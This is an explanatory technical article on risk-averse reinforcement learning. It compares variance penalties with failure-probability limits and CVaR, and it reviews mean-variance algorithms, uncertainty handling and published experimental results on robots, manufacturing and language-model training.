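# Variance penalties and failure-probability limits in risk-averse reinforcement learning

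## Why can a high average reward hide a catastrophic failure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The usual goal is the highest average total reward per attempt. That suits a board game, but in a factory, a car or a robot, behaviour with an excellent average can still carry a small chance of disaster. Risk-averse reinforcement learning methods aim to keep that chance, or the damage, small.

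One risk-averse method subtracts a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely results spread, from the average reward. Another caps the probability of failure at a limit such as 5% or 3.5%. Given the same two options, the methods can favour different ones, because the spread of results is not the same as the chance of disaster.

### Policies, returns and costs

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives either one action or a set of probabilities over several actions for every state. An episode runs from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The return, R, is the total reward the agent collects in one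 episode. Many methods discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The environment is random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the same policy can produce a different return on each run. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the average of that distribution, E[R].

Designers often keep safety out of the reward and record it as a separate number, the cost. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, each step costs one unit for every safety rule the agent is breaking at that moment. The total over an episode is the cost return, C. A Markov decision process with one or more costs to keep within bounds is a constrained Markov decision process. In its usual form the problem is

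$$\max_\pi \; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d,$$

where π is the policy and d is a budget that the designer sets. The framework goes back to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the field's prevalent formalism.

### The robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The fast route earns a return of 20, or −80 if the robot crashes, which happens with probability p. The robot never crashes on the slow route, which earns 32 or −8 with equal chance, depending on traffic.

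| Route | Possible returns | Average at p = 5% | Average at p = 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20, or −80 after a crash | 15 | 16.5 |
| Slow | 32 or −8, equally likely | 12 | 12 |

Suppose a fast route returns 20 if the agent arrives safely and −80 if it crashes, while a slow route returns 12 on average. If the fast route's crash probability is p, its average return is 20(1 − p) − 80p = 20 − 100p, which is 15 at p = 5% and 16.5 at p = 3.5%. This average exceeds the slow route's whenever p is below 8%, so an agent that maximises average return will take the fast route despite the risk of a crash.

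A crash affects the average only through its size multiplied by its probability. At a probability of 5%, it contributes a loss of 4 points, which the rewards from uneventful trips easily outweigh. A route with a reward of exactly 15 on every trip would have the same average and no crashes.

The average can still be a reasonable criterion when crashes do little harm. If a crash only scuffs a bumper and −80 accurately reflects that damage, an operator running a thousand trips can expect about 15,000 points and 50 scuffed bumpers on the fast route, against 12,000 points on the slow one, and may reasonably accept the crashes. But if a crash injures somebody or destroys the only robot, later successes don't make up for it. Either −80 is the wrong penalty, or the harm can't be measured on the same scale as delivery times.

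*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example that Matthias Heger published in 1994, in which two policies have average returns of 311 and 310 (plus the same small discounted term for both) and worst possible returns of 44 and 310. Maximising the average selects the first policy, whose average return is one point higher but whose worst return is 266 points lower. Failures can also be common under the policy with the higher average. In a simulated driving task from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), a short route across hazardous ground earns a higher average reward than a safe detour, even though about 27% of the drives on it end in a crash.

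Recording cost separately helps, but the usual constraint is on the average cost, which can also hide rare, severe failures. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times that budget. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, also object to average costs because they spread the danger of a single moment over a whole trajectory, even though a collision can happen in a single moment.

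Tetteh and Fleming ran the final policies of five standard safe-learning algorithms on three navigation tasks, with 100 episodes for each training run. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average, so the mean cost would have been enough to show that they were unsafe. The one clear case of a policy that was safe on average but unsafe in its worst episodes came from constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, earning a return of 2.9 while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

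### Four measures of risk

Four quantities describe parts of the distribution that the average leaves out.

Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, Var[R] = E[(R − E[R])²]. Returns far above the mean raise it as well as returns far below. The slow route never crashes, but its variance is 400 because its two possible returns are each 20 points from the mean of 12.

The failure probability, p, is the chance that an episode contains a failure, which someone must first define. If only a crash counts, the slow route's −8 is a bad trip but not a failure, so p is zero for that route.

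Value-at-risk (VaR) at level ε is the lowest cost that at most a fraction ε of episodes exceed. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. The choice between them can matter a great deal. In Tetteh and Fleming's example of ninety zero-cost episodes and ten costly ones, VaR at the 10% level is 0 and CVaR is 100.

### Two remedies and what each asks of the user

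The variance penalty changes the quantity that the agent maximises:

$$\max_\pi \; E[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}[R].$$

In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this objective to manufacturing, where a policy with high average product quality may occasionally push the process into an unstable region that damages equipment. They trace the idea to Harry Markowitz's theory of investment portfolios, which also weighs expected profit against variance. Setting β to zero reduces the objective to the average reward.

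The failure limit leaves the objective alone and removes some policies from consideration:

$$\max_\pi \; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon.$$

A limit on the probability of failure is called a chance constraint. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) define failure as entering any unsafe state at any step of the episode. They call the resulting limit a *joint* chance constraint because one probability covers all the steps together. They say this constraint is hard to solve directly, and that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

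With the variance penalty, the user must choose β, the number of points of average return they would give up to reduce the variance by one unit. This is hard to judge because variance is measured in squared points. If the user multiplies every reward by ten, the average return grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so β has to shrink to a tenth of its old value to keep the agent's choices the same.

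To use the limit, the user must define failure and choose ε, the highest probability of failure allowed. Rescaling the rewards doesn't affect this limit. Suppose the fast route has a failure probability of p = 5%. A limit of 5% allows both routes, and the robot takes the fast one because its average reward is 15, compared with 12 for the slow one. A limit of 3.5% rules out the fast route, so the robot takes the slow one. A person can argue for or against 3.5% without knowing what a reward point is worth, though that doesn't make the right limit obvious.

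### Randomness and ignorance

So far p has been a known number. Even a robot that knows p is exactly 5% can't tell whether its next trip will end in a crash, and more experience wouldn't help. This randomness in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty. A robot that has no good estimate of p has a different problem, called epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more experience can reduce. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that epistemic uncertainty is worst in situations the agent has rarely visited.

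A variance penalty and a failure-probability limit both rely on estimates of something the agent may never have seen. Suppose a robot has made 20 trips on a fast route without a crash. If the true crash probability is 5%, the chance of 20 trips without a crash is still about 36% (0.95 to the twentieth power). From these trips alone, the robot would estimate both the variance and the failure probability of the route as zero, so the route would incur no penalty and pass any limit.

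Löhr and colleagues show the same failure in their driving task, where agents plan from a fixed dataset in which the hazardous cells appear only a few times. One agent minimises CVaR using crash probabilities estimated directly from the counts, and it drives straight through the hazard as long as the data contain no crash. Another uses the same risk measure but plans for the worst case in a credal set, which is the whole range of crash probabilities that are plausible given the data. That agent never crashed, however few the observations. The map is small and artificial, designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the benefit on a real road.

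In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) model the unknown transition probabilities as random quantities and apply a risk measure to the resulting return. Robust methods instead maximise the average return under the least favourable model in a given set, without assigning probabilities to the models. This guards against a wrong estimate of p but not, by itself, against a known 5% crash probability, because the objective within each model is still the robot's average return.

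### Failures in training and failures after it

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes while it learns. A crash in a simulator uses only a little computing time, but a crash on a real street does physical damage. García and Fernández therefore define safe reinforcement learning to cover safety during learning, during deployment, or both. A policy can be completely safe in deployment even if learning it was dangerous. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 practice trips on the fast route at p = 5%, crashes about 50 times, and then settles on the slow route for good. The final policy satisfies any limit on failure probability because its own failure probability is zero, which does not include the crashes during training.

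Exploration is part of the cause, because the agent deliberately tries actions whose value it doesn't yet know. A common scheme takes a random action a small fraction of the time, and García and Fernández warn that this can make a helicopter crash constantly. They also argue that in a high-risk environment an agent with no outside knowledge can't avoid every bad state, because it has to visit a state before it can label that state as bad. Demonstrations, advice from a teacher or a safe starting policy can supply some of that knowledge.

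The two formulas apply to one policy at a time, normally the finished one, and don't restrict the policies the agent tries during training. Because Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move from simulators to the real world, they recommended in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reporting both whether the final policy meets its constraints and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports the percentage of policies produced during training that were safe. In its experiments, a method that adjusts its penalty weight as it learns broke the safety limit substantially during training, while two competing methods stayed within it.

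Even a cost rate is an average, so it can hide long runs of unsafe steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two training paths with similar total cost. On one, the agent takes eight unsafe steps in a row inside the forbidden zone, while on the other its longest unsafe stretch is three steps, near the edge. They regard the longer stretch as more harmful and propose measuring such stretches directly.

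### Where the surveys put these methods

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The first branch includes four kinds of criterion. Worst-case criteria evaluate a policy by its least favourable outcome or model. Risk-sensitive criteria, such as the variance penalty, combine return and risk in a single objective with an adjustable parameter. Constrained criteria, such as the failure-probability limit, maximise return subject to bounds. The fourth kind uses measures from finance, such as value at risk (VaR).

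Some works divide the criteria differently. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses only robust and constrained criteria, while *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) treats variance, failure probabilities, VaR and CVaR all as possible constraints.

The four-way scheme sorts methods by the form of the objective, and the quantity inside it can vary. A 2005 method by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki subtracts a weighted *failure probability* from the return, and García and Fernández list it as risk-sensitive. They list a 2012 method by Dotan Di Castro and colleagues, which caps the *variance*, as constrained. A designer therefore chooses both which quantity to control and whether to penalize or cap it, so an argument for capping does not by itself show that variance is the wrong quantity.

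## How does a variance penalty change what an agent learns?

In Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory, an investor decides once how to split money among securities with known average returns and variances. A reinforcement learning agent makes a series of decisions and can react to what happens in between, which makes the same objective much harder to optimise.

*Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) credits an early study of the sequential problem to Sobel, who gave no algorithm for finding the best policy. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, date Sobel's work to 1982 and describe later work. Filar and colleagues penalised the variability of rewards in 1989. Li and Ng solved the multi-period portfolio problem in 2000, but their method hardly applies outside portfolio selection.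 In reinforcement learning, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, showed how an agent could use simulated runs to learn to reduce variance.

### Which variance?

The penalty can apply to the variance of the whole return or to the variance of the individual rewards. The second is the spread of the rewards from all time steps around a single average. Two policies for a two-step task show how much the two variances can differ.

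| Rewards | Average return | Variance of the return | Variance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, then 10 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 and 4, or 6 and 6, equally likely | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The first policy is completely predictable, but its rewards arrive unevenly. The second has even rewards and an uncertain total. A penalty on return variance favours the first policy, and a penalty on per-step variance favours the second.

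*Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2021) builds on a 2020 result by Bisi and colleagues that, with discount factor γ, the return variance is at most the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)². Lowering the per-step variance therefore eventually forces the return variance down, but the bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, it allows the return variance to be up to 10,000 times the per-step variance, and a high per-step variance does not imply a high return variance.

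*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which per-step variance differs from return variance. Every reward on the safe path is fixed, so the return variance is zero whatever the goal is worth. But raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 increases the per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4. A per-step penalty therefore makes the safe path look riskier only because the goal reward is larger.

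### Why ordinary planning fails

Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process, works backwards from the end of the task. It finds the best action in each late state, then uses those results to find the best action one step earlier. This is possible because the average return is the average reward now plus the average of what follows, so the best continuation doesn't depend on what the agent has already earned.

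Variance doesn't add up in this way, because it contains the square of an average:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = E[R^2] - (E[R])^2.$$

*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) traces the failure to this nonlinear term. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-step example. The first step pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. At the second step, the agent can choose a reward of 0 or a reward of 1. (It can also decline to play and earn nothing.)

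Suppose β = 3. An agent that always takes the extra point gets 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that takes the extra point only if it earned nothing at the first step always gets a total of 1, so its variance is zero and its score is 1. The second plan is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers what it earned, because the state at the second step is the same in both cases.

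The plan also falls apart if the agent reconsiders halfway. After a first reward of 1, nothing random remains, so an agent optimising afresh from that point would take the extra point. Under the original plan it leaves the point alone. Economists call this time inconsistency. (Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that mean-variance problems of this kind are computationally hard in general.)

Xia and Yu restore dynamic programming with two changes. They add the reward earned so far to the state, and they replace the unknown average by a fixed guess, y, which they call the pseudo mean. The agent then maximises

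$$E[R] - \beta\,E[(R-y)^2].$$

For a fixed y, this is an ordinary problem because each final total has a definite score. Once the agent has solved it, y is set to the average return of the resulting policy, and the process repeats. The substitution is valid because E[(R − y)²] is smallest when y equals the true average, where it equals the variance.

Xia and Yu prove that this procedure reaches a local optimum, and the two-step example shows why it doesn't always reach a global one. Starting from y = 1, the agent finds the plan that always totals 1, and y stays at 1. Starting from y = 1.5, the best plan is to take the extra point every time. That plan averages 1.5, so y doesn't change and the agent's score stays at 0.75. In their experiments, the method found the global optimum for portfolio selection and a queueing problem, but only local optima for inventory management. *Global Algorithms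 for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a method that reaches a global optimum after finitely many iterations, for undiscounted problems that run forever.

### The gradient, and a bias in it

Most reinforcement learning methods describe the policy by adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. They nudge θ along the gradient, the direction that improves the objective, rather than solving the whole problem backwards.

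Let τ be one complete run and P(τ) its probability under the current policy. For any function f of the return, E[f(R)] is the sum of P(τ)f(R(τ)) over all runs. The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, so

$$\nabla E[f(R)] = E[f(R)\,\omega], \qquad \omega = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The environment's own probabilities disappear from ω because they don't depend on θ, so the agent needn't know them. Setting f(R) to R and then to R² gives the gradient of the penalised objective:

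$$\nabla\big(E[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}[R]\big) = E[R\omega] - \beta\big(E[R^2\omega] - 2\,E[R]\,E[R\omega]\big).$$

A single run gives unbiased estimates of E[Rω] and E[R²ω], but not of the last term, which multiplies two averages. If the agent uses the same run for both averages, its estimate of E[R]E[Rω] is R²ω, and the bracket becomes R²ω − 2R²ω = −R²ω, which has the wrong sign. On average, the agent would then climb E[R] + βE[R²], which rewards large returns of either sign.

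The bias is easier to see in the squared mean itself. The slow delivery route returns 32 or −8 with equal chance, so its mean is 12 and its squared mean is 144. Squaring one observed return gives 1,024 or 64, which average 544. This is too high by 400, the variance of the return. Multiplying the returns of two independent trips removes the bias, because the product is 1,024, −256, −256 or 64 with equal chance, and these average 144.

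This fix is called double sampling. Luo and colleagues point out that it needs no special access to the environment when the agent can collect more runs. In 2012, Tamar and colleagues avoided double sampling by keeping running estimates of the mean and variance and updating them faster than the policy. But every method based on R²ω is still sensitive to large returns, because doubling R quadruples the term.

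### Learning the variance along the way

Many methods use an actor-critic design. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate, Q(s, a), of the average return after taking action a in state s. Temporal-difference learning updates the critic after each step, using the difference between its old estimate and the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next step. This difference is the temporal-difference error, δ.

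A critic can learn variance too. Although variance defeats dynamic programming as a way to *choose* a policy, the variance of a *fixed* policy does satisfy a recursive equation. The older approach tracks the second moment, the average squared return. If V(s) is the average return from state s and M(s) the average squared return, then

$$M(s) = E\big[r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\,V(s') + \gamma^2 M(s')\big],$$

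where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The variance is M(s) − V(s)². Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, extended temporal-difference methods to the variance of the total reward and proved that their algorithms converge.

Computing the variance as M − V², where M is the average squared return and V is the average return, makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in V. Suppose the true average return is 100 and the variance is 4, so M = 10,004. If the critic overestimates V by 1%, at 101, the estimated variance is 10,004 − 10,201 = −197.

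Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, used a direct estimate instead. The difference between the actual return and Q(s, a) has two parts: the error δ on this step, and the discounted difference from the next step onwards. If Q is correct, the later part averages zero whatever happened on this step, so the cross term vanishes when the sum is squared. That leaves

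$$\sigma(s,a) = E\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2\,\sigma(s',a')\big],$$

where σ is the variance, in spite of the symbol. In practice the agent learns σ like any other value function, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount. The estimate is only as good as Q, so Q has to settle first. Jain and colleagues therefore used three step sizes, the largest for Q, a smaller one for the variance and the smallest for the policy.

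In three simulated walking and running tasks, a method with a variance penalty reduced the variance of the return by 93%, 39% and 24% compared with an ordinary algorithm. It also reduced the average return by about 12%, 16% and 14%.

### Mean-variance policy iteration

Zhang and colleagues took the per-step variance and turned its optimisation into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The obstacle is again a squared average, this time of the per-step reward r. They replace it using the identity

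$$(E[r])^2 = \max_y\big(2y\,E[r] - y^2\big),$$

where y is an auxiliary number and the maximum falls at y = E[r]. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to the average per-step reward of the current policy.
2. Hold y fixed and train the policy on the modified reward r − βr² + 2βry.

In the second step the reward depends only on the current state and action, so any standard algorithm works, including one that learns from old data collected under other policies. The modified reward equals r − β(r − y)² plus a constant, so it penalizes every reward far from the current average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next. Combined with a standard robot-control algorithm, their method achieved better risk-adjusted scores than earlier mean-variance methods on simulated robots.

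Early in training, however, this reward can be misleading. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 20, β is 0.1 and the agent hasn't yet found the goal, so y = −1. The modified reward is −0.9 for an ordinary step and 20 − 40 − 4 = −24 for the goal. Luo and colleagues found that this kind of modification stopped their agent from reaching the goal in the maze, even though reaching it carried no risk.

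### The 2026 nonparametric actor-critic

Panda and colleagues aimed to remove the separate variance critic. Their method keeps a single critic and penalises each action by a statistic computed from how the critic's estimates behave during training. They propose two such statistics.

The first, random scaling, adds up how far each Q estimate deviates from its running average during training. The second, the bootstrap, keeps ten extra copies of the Q table. After each step, a separate coin flip for each copy determines whether it is updated, and the statistic is the variance across the copies.

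In the Q-learning version, the agent moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') - \beta\min(\hat V(s',a'),\,c_{\max})\big],$$

where V̂ is the chosen statistic and c_max is a ceiling. The paper writes the subtracted term with a σ, which suggests a standard deviation, but the method takes no square root. It subtracts a clipped variance.

V̂ measures the spread of the estimates of the average return, not the variance of the return itself. The two are often correlated because noisy rewards make the estimates fluctuate. But the estimates also change while the agent is learning, even if the environment is entirely predictable. Disagreement between bootstrap copies mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty, as Panda and colleagues acknowledge, and more data can reduce it without making the returns less variable. The update also subtracts a penalty at every step, so even with a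 perfect estimate of the remaining variance, it would count the same future noise several times and the result would differ from E[R] − βVar[R].

Panda and colleagues prove that the Q-learning version converges to a unique solution and that the actor-critic version converges to stationary points of its penalised objective. The proofs require only that the penalty stay below its ceiling, so they don't depend on the variance estimate being accurate. But they would also hold for a constant penalty that had no effect on behaviour, so they don't show that variance falls. Panda and colleagues note that the solutions generally differ from those for the true variance, and that the difference vanishes as β approaches zero, where the penalty also stops having an effect.

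The evidence for the method comes from experiments. In a 12 × 12 grid, the agent earns 50 points at the goal, and a patch in the middle gives random rewards with the same average as the ordinary squares. An agent that maximizes only the average return has no reason to avoid the patch. With random scaling and β = 0.1, the variance of the return fell 83%, from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average stayed roughly the same. In a continuous version of the grid, both estimators reduced the variance by 40–50%.

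The second test concerns the manufacture of superconducting wire. Panda and colleagues fitted a model to 58,240 sensor readings from a production line, and the agent adjusted the heater's current and voltage in the resulting simulation. The goal was a high and steady critical current, the most current the wire can carry without resistance. These are the results for random scaling, averaged over ten training runs:

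| β | Mean critical current (A) | Standard deviation of return | Late standard deviation of current (A) | Average of worst tenth of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 6.78 | 55.4 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 5.11 | 28.2 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 2.52 | 14.1 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 2.52 | 9.6 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 4.16 | 21.3 | 53.43 |

At β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return fell by 63% and that of the current late in the run by 74%, while the mean current fell by 6.3%. In Panda and colleagues' table, no other setting beats β = 1 on both mean current and spread, and β = 1 has the best average over the worst tenth of episodes. The table therefore doesn't support their view that β = 1 is too strong and worse on both measures.

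The baseline is also unreliable. With β = 0 there is no penalty, so the random-scaling and bootstrap versions should behave alike, but the standard deviation of the return was 6.78 with random scaling and 4.48 with the bootstrap. Both versions reached 2.52 at their best, so the bootstrap's smaller reduction (44% against 63%) comes entirely from its lower starting point. Panda and colleagues also designed the simulation's noise to grow near the limits of the heater's range and after abrupt adjustments, and the agent learned to avoid those conditions. This is good evidence that the penalty can steer an agent away from noisy regions, but weaker evidence of how much steadier a real production line would become.

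### A separate target for each time step

The per-step penalty has a flaw that a different group addressed in 2026. It compares every reward with one common average, so it punishes a schedule of rewards that is uneven but completely predictable. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, give each time step its own target, the average reward at that step:

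$$E\Big[\sum_i \gamma^{\,i-1}(r_i - \bar r_i)^2\Big].$$

A two-step problem illustrates the difference. The agent picks a number a. The first reward is a random draw with mean a and standard deviation a, and the second is 1 minus the first. The return is always 1, so return variance is zero for every choice. The common-average penalty is smallest at a = 1/4, where the agent accepts some randomness to make the two rewards more equal. With separate targets, the penalty is 2a², so the best choice is a = 0, which removes the randomness.

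The same thing happens in a more realistic task, selling a million shares over five days. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly exposes the trader to market movements. A very risk-averse trader should therefore sell everything at once. The agent trained with the common-average penalty never did this, however large β was, because an immediate sale puts the whole loss on the first day and makes the daily results uneven. With separate targets, the policies ranged from equal daily sales at β = 0 to an immediate sale at high β.

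For tasks of fixed length, Cacciamani and colleagues prove that their measure bounds the return variance, up to a constant factor. The bound fails when an episode can end at a random time. If each step pays exactly 1 point until a random stop, every reward matches its target and the penalty is zero, but the total is uncertain. In a grid world with random episode lengths, agents trained on their objective also took some strange detours near the goal. The measure suits problems where the timing of rewards is predictable, which includes many trading tasks but few tasks where a robot might crash.

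### Choosing β

Researchers usually try several values of β and keep one that gives an acceptable trade-off. On the grid, Panda and colleagues tried seven values between 0.001 and 0.3 and chose the one with the lowest return variance among those that reduced the average return by no more than 5%. Jain and colleagues chose the settings with the highest average return and used variance to break ties. They also found that a very large weight suppresses exploration and spoils learning, and suggested changing the weight over the course of training.

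A β tuned for one method may not suit another. In the grid, the selected β was 0.002 for the older method with a variance critic, 0.01 for random scaling and 0.005 for the bootstrap. These values don't rank the agents by caution, because β multiplies a different quantity in each method. On the superconductor task, the bootstrap needed a β ten times larger than random scaling did to reach the same standard deviation.

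The penalty weight β converts squared points into points, so it has to change when the rewards are rescaled. Luo and colleagues proposed replacing variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent returns. For the slow delivery route, the Gini deviation is 10 points, while the variance is 400 squared points. The Gini deviation grows in proportion to the rewards, so rescaling them doesn't require a new penalty weight.

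One way to interpret the variance penalty's weight, β, is to find the guaranteed return the agent would accept in place of a risky one. A guaranteed return has no variance, so its score equals its value. At a 5% crash probability, the fast delivery route has an average return of 15 and a variance of 475, while the slow route, which never crashes, has an average of 12 and a variance of 400. The agent switches to the slow route once β exceeds 0.04. But at β = 0.04 the slow route scores 12 − 0.04 × 400 = −4, so the agent would accept a guaranteed loss of 4 points in its place. An operator who finds that far too cautious has to choose a smaller β, and the agent then takes the fast route.

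## When does a variance penalty prevent rare catastrophes, and when does it miss them?

A variance penalty makes disasters rarer if policies with less variance also have fewer disasters. Whether they do depends on the shape of the return distribution and on whether the harm affects the return at all.

### Where mean and variance are enough

Suppose returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance) fix the probability of every shortfall:

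$$P(R \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here t is any threshold, and Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. If a return below zero counts as a failure, a policy with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 fails with probability Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. Cutting the standard deviation to 8 at the same mean lowers the probability to 3.0%. A policy meets a 5% limit if its mean is at least 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, and a 3.5% limit if the gap is at least 1.81 standard deviations.

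The penalty also has an exact justification when returns are normal. Economists often model a cautious investor as someone who values a return x at −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more caution. For normal returns with mean μ and variance σ², the average of this value is −exp(−αμ + α²σ²/2), which is highest where μ − (α/2)σ² is highest. This investor therefore makes the same choices as an agent with a variance penalty of weight β = α/2, as Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) point out in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*.

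Returns tend to be close to normally distributed when they add up many small, independent contributions. A rare crash violates this condition because a single event dominates the return. At a 5% crash probability, the fast delivery route has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 21.8. Under a normal distribution with those values, the chance of a return of −80 or worse would be about one in 150,000, but the actual chance is one in twenty.

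Variance is also the right target when variability is itself the harm. Piribauer and colleagues give traffic control and energy grids as examples, since uneven throughput causes traffic jams in one and leaves surplus energy that is hard to store in the other. Many factory processes are similar. If the damage grows with the square of the distance between a measurement X and its target T, the average damage is proportional to

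$$E[(X-T)^2] = \mathrm{Var}[X] + (E[X]-T)^2,$$

so reducing the variance of X reduces the damage directly, whatever the shape of the distribution. The penalty has to apply to X, though, and the variance of the total return may be a different quantity.

### Variance as a warning about unreliable data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of records. The records often come from several policies of uneven quality, so the same action in the same situation may have led to success in one record and failure in another. In *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, Kang and Kwon (2026) treat this spread in outcomes as a sign that the action is unreliable. Their agent generates several candidate actions, predicts a distribution of returns for each, and takes the action with the highest "variance-averse expectation".

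The agent averages reweighted returns and, despite the name, never computes a variance. It multiplies the probability of each possible return z by (1 − C(z))^δ, where C(z) is the chance of a return no higher than z, then rescales the weights and takes the average. High returns therefore count for less. In the idealised form, with δ a whole number, the result equals the expected lowest return among δ + 1 independent draws. At the default setting of δ = 2, a 5% chance of a crash counts as if it were 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

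Kang and Kwon swapped other rules into the same agent and tuned each one separately for each task. One was entropic risk, which averages an exponential of the return. These are the success rates on three simulated maze tasks, in per cent:

| Task | Plain average | CVaR | Entropic risk | Mean minus variance | Variance-averse expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 77 | 83 | 79 | 80 | 87 |
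| Four-legged robot, maze with random teleporters | 38 | 54 | 44 | 46 | 71 |
| Four-legged robot, erratic exploration data | 84 | 2 | 86 | 85 | 93 |

The ordinary variance penalty beat the plain average every time, but by only 1 to 8 points. CVaR did better than the variance penalty on two tasks but failed almost completely on the third, a failure that Kang and Kwon attribute to excessive caution. Their own rule can fail in the same way. On one version of the third task, its success rate fell from 93.6% at δ = 2 to zero at δ = 5.

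A failure in these tests is a run that doesn't reach its goal, so the table is evidence about reliability, not rare disasters. Most of the benchmark tasks also have no randomness in the environment, so the spread in returns comes mainly from the mix of good and bad records. Kang and Kwon warn that some variance is unavoidable in a truly random environment, and that penalising it can make an agent too cautious even about well-tested actions.

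### Variance across the scores for one answer

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) describes a language-model method from researchers at Apple that penalises a different variance. In its medical training, a model writes several answers to each question, and a judge scores every answer on between 5 and 17 criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. If the trainer averages the scores, an answer can make up for leaving out something essential by communicating well.

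RVPO first standardises each criterion's scores across the answers to the same question. It then combines the standardised scores Z of one answer into a single number, where the mean and variance run over that answer's criteria:

$$A = -\frac{\ln \text{mean}(e^{-kZ})}{k} \approx \text{mean}(Z) - \frac{k}{2}\,\text{variance}(Z).$$

The approximation holds when the differences between the scores, multiplied by k, are small. As k grows, A approaches the answer's lowest score. The variance is therefore "not across rollouts", as Montero and colleagues put it.

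They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring rubrics. At 14 billion parameters, RVPO's best score averaged 0.254 over five training runs, against 0.207 for a method that averages the standardised scores. By the end of training, RVPO had fallen to 0.217 and the averaging method to 0.042. A version with an explicit variance penalty did about as well as RVPO at 7 billion parameters, but at 3 billion it ended training at 0.023, against 0.154 for RVPO.

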